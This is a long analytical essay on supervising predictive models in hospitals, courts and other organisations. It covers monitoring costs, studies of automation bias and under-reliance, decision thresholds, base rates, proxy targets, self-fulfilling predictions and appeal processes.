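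In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. They recommend that a bank keep an inventory of its models, compare their outputs with real outcomes, and monitor models it buys as well as those it builds. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI. Regulators won't criticise a bank simply for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It is a useful description of good supervision, but ignoring it is less risky for a bank than one might expect of regulatory guidance.

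### Cost, and hospitals without the staff

Monitoring is expensive, and participants at the NIST workshops said that some organisations avoid it for this reason. In the example, two people who each read 50 files a month, at 15 minutes a file, would spend a total of about 300 hours a year, in addition to the analyst's time. The expense is reasonable for a large hospital if an undetected decline could mean 60 more missed patients a year.

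A hospital a tenth of the size would have only 60 deteriorating patients a year. It could read fewer files, but it would need two and a half years to collect the 150 cases that the larger hospital sees in a quarter. Hiring an analyst wouldn't help much, because the hospital would still have too few cases.

Small hospitals could pool their counts, or the developer could pool them for all its customers. But a fault at one hospital, such as a badly connected laboratory feed, can go unnoticed in an average across 30 hospitals, so each hospital would still have to check its own inputs. This is more manageable because a faulty feed affects many patients' scores, including those of patients who never deteriorate, and so shows up quickly.

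The banking regulators limit the work of supervision by matching it to a model's "materiality", which depends on how much a bank's decisions rely on the model and how important the model's purpose is. A hospital could sensibly do the same, and supervise its deterioration score more closely than a model that predicts demand for parking. Exempting small organisations is harder to justify in medicine than in banking, because a missed cardiac arrest is as serious in a small hospital as in a large one, whereas a bad model at a small bank mostly threatens that bank. If a hospital can't supervise a high-stakes model even with outside help, it has a good reason not to use the model, unless its care is clearly worse without it.

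### Privacy and the division of duties

A detailed log makes it easier to find faults but does more harm if it leaks. Removing names may not be enough to hide a patient's identity, because the time of an event and a few details can reveal it. The hospital can keep the individual records and send the developer only totals. The developer will then know if the model is missing more patients, but may need the records to work out why.

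The problem is worst with sensitive data such as ethnicity. A hospital can't find out whether its model fails one ethnic group more often unless it knows who belongs to that group. The Omnibus doesn't oblige deployers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but it allows them to use such data in exceptional cases, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and requires them to delete it afterwards.

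Workshop participants also asked repeatedly who should monitor the model and who should fix any problems found. The developer understands the model and can compare results across customers, while the hospital knows the outcomes and how its staff use the score. Each may assume that the other is monitoring the model. A contract could require the hospital to report missed patients every quarter, and the developer to announce updates in advance and pass on faults found elsewhere. The developer's obligations may be hard to enforce, because companies have little incentive to report incidents and much of the relevant information is proprietary.

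Banking regulators expect a bank to validate and monitor a vendor's model even if the vendor withholds the code. This is a sensible default for hospitals too, because a hospital that cannot repair the model can still stop using it.

### Compliance on paper

An organisation can document each of these steps without actually supervising the model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, a way to escalate problems and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

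A company could produce most of that on paper as well, but a history of decisions would be harder to fake. An inspector could ask the hospital when the count of missed patients last passed its limit, who decided what to do and how long it took. If the count has never passed the limit, the hospital could hold a drill, adding false results to a copy of its records to see whether the owner notices. Bainbridge warned that artificial failures would destroy operators' trust in a system, but the nurses would never see the false results.

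Green objects that human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. The same objection applies to a supervision plan that nobody carries out. A hospital might buy a doubtful model because the plan is meant to catch any problems, and then cut the analyst's post in the next budget. The banking regulators assign internal auditors to judge whether a bank's supervision is rigorous and effective, but not to repeat the supervision. A hospital's auditors could do the same, provided they check what the owner did in the past year as well as the plan.

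## How often people follow wrong predictions, and whether a human check helps

People sometimes follow a model when it is wrong and sometimes reject it when it is right. Sceptics about human checks expect the first mistake, while those who want fewer overrides expect the second, and they disagree about how often each happens and which does more harm. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI.

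The experiments used different scores, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. It is corrected slightly because small experiments tend to exaggerate differences. If people working alone average 70% on a task, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and people with an AI average 76.4%, *g* is 0.64. For scores that follow a bell curve, this means the average person with the AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

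| People with the AI, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and the AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than alone, but when the AI alone outperformed people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. With bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. A possible explanation is that people who are good at a task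 are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

People score below the AI only when their wrong overrides outnumber their correct ones, so wrong overrides caused the losses. With the hotel reviews, wrong overrides outnumbered correct ones by four in every 100 reviews. With the birds, correct overrides outnumbered wrong ones by 17 in 100, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes.

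Vaccaro and colleagues say over-reliance and under-reliance are both possible reasons for poor results. But when a person makes the final choice and the answer is either right or wrong, over-reliance can't explain a score below the AI's. The losses with a stronger AI are therefore better evidence for the second view than for the sceptics'. They don't refute the sceptics, because the people judging hotel reviews may have accepted most of the AI's mistakes and still lost more by overruling it when it was right.

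The averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. About 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better party came from real differences between experiments, not chance. Most of the AI systems were also simpler than today's. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted, which might suggest that the problem was going away.

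A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gives little support to that hope. It pooled 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less secure because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. Both figures also rely on AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

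*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) raises another objection to the 2024 analysis, that people in experiments have too little chance to learn how to work with an AI. This is plausible, because someone who never finds out which outputs were wrong can't learn when to override them. But many real jobs provide no better feedback than the experiments do.

### What people do when the advice is wrong

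A pooled average combines people's responses to right and wrong AI outputs. To see how people handle the wrong ones, researchers plant errors or choose cases that the AI gets wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how errors in ChatGPT-4o's recommendations affected physicians' diagnoses. In the study, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they could choose whether to consult the recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared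 with 90.5% for the other group.

The averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm on those three, the whole loss fell on the three with bad advice, where the physicians' first choice would still have been right about 62% of the time. The trial had no group working without AI, so, as in the mammography study, the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

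In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without help. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate. The AI was a working model, and the researchers did not add errors to its output. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the level needed for a common genetic test.

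In 67 of the 560 aided assessments, participants crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38 (about 7% of all aided assessments). Some participants might have changed their minds after two weeks even without the AI, but no group repeated the task unaided to test this.

The AI nevertheless brought the participants' estimates closer to the truth on average. This can happen even with the extra mistakes at the 25% line. Suppose the true figure is 27% and a pathologist first says 40%. If she changes her estimate to 24% after seeing the AI's prediction, she is ten points closer to the truth but on the wrong side of the line. The change helps if the laboratory needs a good estimate, but not if it needs a yes-or-no decision.

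In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the AI they used almost always got the answers wrong.

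In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. A later experiment with 843 people also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | Said "I don't know" | Correct | Asked the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
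| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | – |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 5.27 of 6 questions |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | – |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 4.53 of 6 questions |

IBM's news site, IBM Think, reports that access to AI cut overall accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%. Results from the individual experiments suggest that these figures cover only people with no money at stake. With money at stake, people with AI were right 14–17% of the time. In one experiment, confidence among people with no money at stake rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 with access to AI, although their accuracy fell.

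The experiments are better evidence that people can't tell when an AI is likely to be wrong than that they will follow any answer at all. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had no obvious way to know how bad the AI was on these questions, so this doesn't quite follow. With ten cents to win or lose, following the AI was a good bet for anyone who thought it was right more than half the time. People used to chatbots that answer most film questions correctly could reasonably think so. The researchers also found that some of the strongest models available often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

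People say "I don't know" less often when they see an AI's answer, and this still matters for human checks. A reviewer who can't judge an output should say so and pass the case on or order another test, but she will do this less often if seeing an answer makes her feel that she knows. In the last of the five experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a risk score does in a patient's file. With no money at stake, people then declined to answer only 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

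Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for letting an AI's answer replace one's own judgement. As Marcoccia and colleagues describe the experiments, Shaw and Nave secretly controlled whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure removed the effect. The researchers didn't measure how often people would have declined to answer.

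People who research a model's answers can become more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues found this when they asked people to assess long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

### Law students who caught most of an AI's mistakes

A study of court cases found more favourable results. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can issue a default judgment, so the creditor wins without a contest. Somebody should first check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Los Angeles court to build an assistant for this check, described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. It used a language model to assess seven requirements and quoted the passages in the filings that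 supported each recommendation.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Those who had it were 26% faster and were right on about 94% of requirements on average, compared with 88% for those who didn't. The assistant alone was right on about 93%. People in the pooled experiments usually made a stronger AI's results worse, but the students with the assistant didn't. They did slightly better than it on six of the seven requirements, though the advantage could be due to chance.

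Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but still followed some that people working alone would have avoided. They did only about one percentage point better than the assistant alone. The assistant was wrong on about seven requirements in 100, so correcting half of its mistakes would have gained the students three or four points. They must therefore also have overturned roughly 3% of its correct recommendations.

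A court can't let the assistant decide alone, however, so the more relevant comparison is with what the court does now. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case. The court had granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, although six had defects serious enough for rejection. Even if attorneys miss some of the assistant's mistakes, their checks may be much better with its help than without it.

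There is still little evidence on the errors that matter most. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect serious enough for rejection. The students caught 82% of these with the assistant and 73% without, a difference of one case. They had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, which the court's usual procedure lacks.

### Is under-reliance the commoner fault?

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) say that under-reliance (rejecting correct outputs) is more common across human–AI systems than over-reliance (following wrong ones), though they add that context matters a great deal. They cite a 2025 systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues for this claim rather than their own experiment, but they give no numbers from the review and don't say how it counted the two faults. Without those details, the claim isn't strong evidence that the same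 holds elsewhere.

Their own results seem to support this. They ran a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs, and then chose a final answer. When the first answer was wrong and an AI offered the right one, teams failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time. When the first answer was right and an AI was wrong, teams switched to a wrong answer 1.7% of the time.

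These percentages leave out most of the wrong advice that the teams followed. On about half of the 1,440 decisions, the team had no first answer or little confidence in one. Teams then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time, and the answer they adopted was wrong in about 27% of cases. By a rough calculation, teams accepted wrong answers from an AI on about 190 decisions. Nearly all of these fall outside the 1.7%, because the team had no right answer to abandon. By the same calculation, teams missed a right answer from an AI only about 20 times.

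Teams followed wrong answers several times more often than they rejected right ones. If every wrong answer followed counts as over-reliance, the tournament doesn't support a general claim that under-reliance is more common. The players may still have acted reasonably, because a team with no idea of the answer loses nothing by accepting a suggestion that is right 73% of the time.

The quiz shows that people and AI can work well together. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for an AI chosen at random. Someone who always picked the better of the two AIs' answers would have scored 77.6%. The organisers helped by choosing questions on which people and AI had different strengths. When the AIs disagreed, players picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% later, but feedback in most hospitals is slower and less reliable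 than in a quiz.

Better evidence of under-reliance comes from cases where people gain little from a much stronger model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians would have gained far more by copying its answers. The bail judges and radiologists discussed earlier also made too little use of good predictions. Under-reliance can therefore do more harm than over-reliance when the model is much better than the person, though nobody has shown that it is more common in general.

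### Why the measured rates differ so much

The published rates range from under 2% in the quiz to 65% among the undergraduates in Skitka's simulated flights. Much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers count. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and a person reviewing the cases alone would get 60 of those 100 right. When she sees the model's output, she follows the wrong prediction on 15 of the 60 and on 35 of the other 40.

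| Measure of over-reliance | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgements abandoned, out of all cases | 15 of 1,000 | 1.5% |
| Right judgements abandoned, out of wrong outputs she would have got right alone | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Wrong outputs followed, out of all wrong outputs | 50 of 100 | 50% |

A newspaper could report any of these as the rate at which she follows bad advice. The 7% in the pathology study is the first kind of rate, 38 errors out of all 560 assessments. If the AI was wrong in 150 of those assessments and the participants would have been right without it, the same 38 errors would give a rate of 25%. Skitka's 65% is the third kind, a share of all wrong instructions.

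The first measure rises with the share of wrong advice, even when people's habits stay the same. If the model above were wrong on 500 cases instead of 100, the first rate would rise from 1.5% to 7.5% and the other two wouldn't change. Researchers usually include many errors because they need enough to study. In the physicians' trial, half the recommendations in one group were faulty. If only one in ten had been faulty and the physicians had reacted to each the same way, their average score would have dropped by about 2 points instead of 12.

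But when errors are rare, people may stop looking for them. Margondai and colleagues describe a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. An experiment in which the model often errs may therefore exaggerate how often a good model misleads people, but understate how likely they are to accept any one of its errors.

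How often people follow wrong predictions also depends on how much effort it takes to check and correct them. Worledge and colleagues' assistant pointed students to the relevant passage, so they could often confirm or reject a recommendation by reading a few lines. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to review annotations suggested by an AI. Requiring some of them to correct the errors they flagged led them to accept more wrong suggestions. A manager who asks reviewers to fix every mistake they report may therefore get fewer reports. People who were sceptical about AI found errors more reliably, so results also depend on who takes part.

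Experts have better answers of their own to compare with the model's. In the pathology study, people with more years of experience moved less towards the AI's estimate. Experience can also make people reject good advice. In the quiz, some of the strongest teams relied on the AI too little and some of the weakest relied on it too much, while middling teams came closest to relying on it the right amount. An experiment on students may therefore overestimate how often specialists follow wrong outputs and underestimate how often they overrule right ones.

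In the film experiments, an incentive of ten cents a question made people consult the AI less and raised their accuracy, but they still did worse than people without the AI. Larger incentives might have more effect, though a reviewer's pay seldom depends on whether each decision was right and is more likely to depend on how many cases she finishes.

The AI misled participants 19 times in the half of the pathology assessments that had a ten-second limit, and 19 times in the other half. But participants gave its estimates more weight when rushed, and the estimates that wrongly crossed the line were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the limit. With so few cases, the difference in error size could be due to chance. A ten-second countdown also differs from a long queue of patients or court files. The law students had time to read the passages that the assistant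 quoted, but a court attorney with four minutes for a 55-page file may read only the recommendation.

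## How the setting changes the harm done by a wrong prediction

The harm done by a wrong prediction depends on what people do because of it, as well as on how often they follow it. A clinic that wrongly expects a patient to miss an appointment may make an unnecessary reminder call, while a court that wrongly expects a defendant to miss a hearing may keep him in jail for months. The court's mistake is much more serious, even if the two predictions are equally inaccurate and the people who follow them are equally careless.

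### When an error changes the decision

An organisation that acts on a prediction can act needlessly, at a cost *C*<sub>FP</sub> (for "false positive"), or fail to act on a real case, at a cost *C*<sub>FN</sub> ("false negative"). If the true risk is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>, because it will be needless with probability 1 − *p*. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Acting is the better choice when the second cost is larger than the first, which rearranges to

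*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

Suppose a score puts someone's risk at 55% when the true risk is 30%. One organisation uses the score to decide who gets a support call, and another uses it to decide whom to detain. The same error could lead to an unneeded call from the first organisation and an unjustified detention by the second.

| | Support call | Detention |
|---|---|---|
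| Cost of a needless action | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a missed case | 20 | 1 |
| Decision threshold | About 5% | 50% |
| Decision at the score of 55% | Call | Detain |
| Decision at the true risk of 30% | Call | Release |

Suppose a model overstates a person's risk of offending, which is really 30%. If the prediction is used to offer support calls, the error does no harm when the person would get a call at the true risk too. If a court uses the same prediction to decide whether to detain the person, the error can lead to a wrongful detention. Detaining 100 people with a true risk of 30% would mean holding 70 of them needlessly to prevent 30 offences.

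The error changes the decision only if the threshold for acting lies between 30% and 55%, which means that a missed case is between about 0.8 and 2.3 times as bad as a needless action. It is also debatable whether the two mistakes are equally bad in detention decisions. A court that considered a wrongful detention nine times as bad as a missed offence would have a threshold of 90% and release the person whether the risk was 30% or 55%.

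A developer who trains a model only to be accurate has unintentionally chosen to treat false alarms and missed cases as equally harmful, which implies a threshold of 50%. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem "insensitivity to impact" and describes a comparison in which dermatologists over-diagnosed cancer in moles that were hard to classify. This lowered their measured accuracy, but it is what a careful doctor should do. If a mole has a 20% chance of being malignant, the most accurate answer is "benign", but few patients would want their doctor to dismiss it without further tests.

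The harm counted for a missed case should also include only what acting would have prevented. If the support call helps only half of the people who need it, this figure falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold rises from about 5% to 9%. If nothing the organisation can do would help, even a perfectly accurate prediction is not worth acting on.

### The same alarm in a different population

How far people can trust an alarm depends on the base rate, the share of people who have the condition. This is true even of a test that flags 90% of people who have the condition (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (90% specificity).

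| Of 1,000 people tested | A fifth have the condition | One in a hundred has it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 180 of 200 | 9 of 10 |
| False alarms | 80 of 800 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 8% |

The test is 90% accurate in both populations, so accuracy alone does not show the difference. An alarm that is right 8% of the time would still justify the support call, but it would be a very poor reason to detain anyone.

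Challen and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer model trained on photographs of lesions biopsied in a clinic. They think it may do worse at screening the general public, whose lesions look different and whose risk is lower. Developers sometimes create such a mismatch deliberately, because many models learn best from roughly equal numbers of people with and without a condition. If a model trained this way gives a 90% probability, but only one person in a hundred has the condition, the correct probability is about 8%. The developer can correct for this, but a user who doesn't know about the training data can't tell whether the developer did.

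The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that US courts use before trial, has had a similar problem. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. But *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that in some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. The thresholds for detention are therefore far too low in those places, and courts detain too many people. Collecting more cases wouldn't help unless they came from places with similar rates of reoffending.

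A low base rate does less harm if an organisation uses the scores only to rank people. A charity that gives its 50 places to the 50 people with the highest scores will choose the same people even if every score is ten times too high.

### A score that moves to a new purpose

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could also use it in sentencing.

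Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high COMPAS scores and a warning that the scores weren't meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to 11 years, six of them in prison.

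Overestimating an offender's risk can do much more harm in sentencing than in treatment planning. A corrections department that makes this mistake may send him to a course he doesn't need, while a judge who makes it may take away years of his freedom.

The state's supreme court nevertheless upheld the sentence. It agreed that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and added that a score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, a judge may still consider a score when deciding that question, setting terms of probation, or diverting someone from prison. In practice, the question of community safety is hard to separate from the decision to imprison, because if a judge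 decides that an offender can't live safely in the community, prison is usually the only option left.

The court also required sentencing reports to carry warnings about COMPAS, including that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. These warnings may offer little protection, since telling Skitka's students to verify every instruction made no significant difference to their errors.

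It isn't clear that the score harmed Loomis. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, but it is hard for a judge to know what he would have decided without information he has already seen.

### A target that stands in for the real goal

A model can predict its target accurately and still do harm if the target isn't what the organisation cares about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year.

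The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Benefit is difficult to predict, so they assumed the patients with the greatest health needs would benefit most. The algorithm used future health care costs as a proxy for need. This second substitution caused the bias, because unequal access to care means the US spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

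Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme of extra help. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. The researchers estimate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. Slides published by the National Academies describe a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the cutoff were equally ill. The increase is therefore an estimate of how far the selection was from equal treatment, not a result from a hospital that changed what the algorithm predicts.

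The slides also report that the algorithm was well calibrated by race for total costs. An insurer that only wanted to forecast next year's spending could have used the same predictions without treating anyone unfairly. The harm came from using them to decide who needed care. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the problem. A doctor considering one patient at a time would have been unlikely to notice that patients of one race had to be sicker than patients of another to get the same score.

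Wang and colleagues point out a similar problem in criminal justice. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records contain only arrests and reports. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, a model trained on arrests will overestimate the difference in crime between them.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Some predictions change the outcome they are about. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts who will survive six months and reserves the treatment for those with the best prospects. These patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones, so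 the hospital treats the patients who benefit least.

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with each type of tumour, and used to give everyone radiotherapy. The treatment makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours, but raises six-month survival with fast-growing ones from 30% to 50%.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
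| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises because the patients predicted to do badly now do worse. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might conclude that the model had improved.

Calibration gets worse in this example because the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 30% now survive. It would also get worse if acting on a prediction saved lives, as when doctors prevent heart attacks that a model had predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes, either because it changed nobody's treatment or because the changes had no effect.

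The harm depends on whether people predicted to do badly get more help or less. A hospital that sends a nurse to every patient with a high risk score may prevent some of the predicted outcomes, but one that withdraws treatment from patients with poor prospects may make the predictions come true. Challen and colleagues warn that a system which keeps learning from its results can make this worse. The hospital in the example would retrain its model on the new deaths, and the model would then predict even worse outcomes for patients with fast-growing tumours.

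Van Amsterdam and colleagues give proofs only for a deliberately simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody, and they don't document a hospital where this happened. The danger is still realistic, because doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients whose prospects seem too poor. The best test would be to give the model to randomly chosen doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose doctors don't have it.

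Low-risk predictions can be dangerous too. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives the example of pneumonia, where a seemingly accurate prediction of low risk can mislead the people deciding which patients need urgent care. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that rated patients with asthma as less likely to return to hospital, because hospitals had often put them in intensive care and treated them well. A hospital that withheld intensive care because of the low score would remove the cause of the good results.

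Similar effects occur outside medicine. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, and that charging a borrower more because they are predicted to default can make them more likely to do so. For this reason, *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues that organisations should design and evaluate predictive systems as interventions, not as isolated prediction tasks. An organisation that did this would check whether people fared better with the system than without it, as well as whether its predictions were accurate.

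### Scale and the chance to appeal

An error does more harm when it affects many people and they can't get it corrected. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud, and the prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned. Wang and colleagues present the case as a failure of an automated system whose decisions people could not effectively contest. Strict repayment rules and the conduct of officials also contributed to the damage, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of a bad prediction.

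An official who wrongly accuses 2% of the people whose files she reads makes ten wrong accusations in 500 files, while a model with the same error rate makes 20,000 in a million. The model's errors are also likely to fall repeatedly on the same kinds of people. A family that one official misjudges may get a fairer hearing from the next, but running the same model again on the same data will usually give the same answer.

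A good appeal process reduces the harm done by a false positive, and so lowers the decision threshold. Suppose a benefits office stops payments to people whom a model suspects of fraud, and that missing a real fraud does 4 units of harm. If an appeal restores wrongly stopped payments within a month, a false positive might do 1 unit of harm, and the threshold is a 20% probability of fraud. If the appeal takes a year, a false positive might do 12 units of harm, and the threshold is 75%. An office that stops payments at 20% but takes a year to hear appeals does a lot of unjustified harm.

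To appeal effectively, people need to know what data the decision used, how the model used them, and where to get a mistake corrected. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his COMPAS report, but not how the model weighted them, because Northpointe kept the weights secret. Good appeals also take a lot of staff time. If 30,000 wrongly accused parents each appealed, and each appeal took three hours, the work would occupy about 50 officials for a year. Wang and colleagues think this expense undermines the savings that organisations hope for when they automate decisions. An organisation can avoid the expense by offering no real appeal, but then the people it misjudges bear the losses.

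### Chatbots and purposes nobody tested

A hospital's risk score has a stated purpose, so somebody can choose a threshold for it and test it on suitable patients, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose. *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion essay credited to Adam Stein and chatbots, describes a hypothetical office worker who asks a chatbot whether a contract clause is enforceable, skims the answer and sends an email based on it. The company that built the chatbot can't know whether that email will settle a minor query or a large lawsuit.

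The user therefore has to judge whether the answer is good enough for the purpose, often without knowing how accurate the chatbot is on such questions. Stein argues that people without expertise may not know what a good answer looks like, or even notice that something has gone wrong. He thinks experts are safer because they retain the skill to catch errors. That may be too optimistic, since wrong suggestions often misled even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study. But the radiologists at least had a professional standard to compare the suggestions with, while Stein's office worker has none.

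The way a model is used can also change gradually. In another of Stein's examples, a hiring manager starts by asking a chatbot to summarise applications, then relies on its rankings and reads fewer applications himself. No one tested whether the chatbot was good at choosing who gets an interview, because using it that way was never a deliberate decision.

The FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug submissions addresses part of this problem. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) explains that the guidance defines a model's risk by the model's influence on a decision and the seriousness of the consequences, much as banking regulators define materiality. The same chatbot would then be low-risk when it corrects a report's grammar and high-risk when it chooses which patients' data to include.

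An organisation can only apply this test to uses it knows about. Baser found that 3 of 1,391 documents from health technology assessment, which informs decisions about which treatments to pay for, disclosed any use of AI, although surveys put use at 25% to 81%. This gap suggests that a manager who relies on disclosure will miss many uses, but it doesn't measure how many people are hiding their use of AI, because the surveys didn't cover the same documents.

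### Whether organisations should predict at all

Wang, Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan think many of these problems are too basic for better engineering to fix. They use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. The term covers COMPAS, but not a model that detects a tumour already visible on a scan.

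Wang and colleagues checked eight widely used systems, including tools for hiring, lending and child protection, against seven objections. They found at least some evidence for every objection in every system, though more than half of it was partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to company secrecy and a lack of published research. They conclude that such a system should count as illegitimate until those who want to use it can justify it. In the version published in 2024, they argue that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

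An obvious reply is that people who decide without a model have many of the same defects.

| Objection | Example | Do unaided decisions share the defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Tutoring won't keep a student who is leaving because she is moving city | Partly, but a teacher can ask why she is leaving |
| The target differs from the real goal | Arrests stand in for crimes | Mostly, since judges also learn about crime from arrests |
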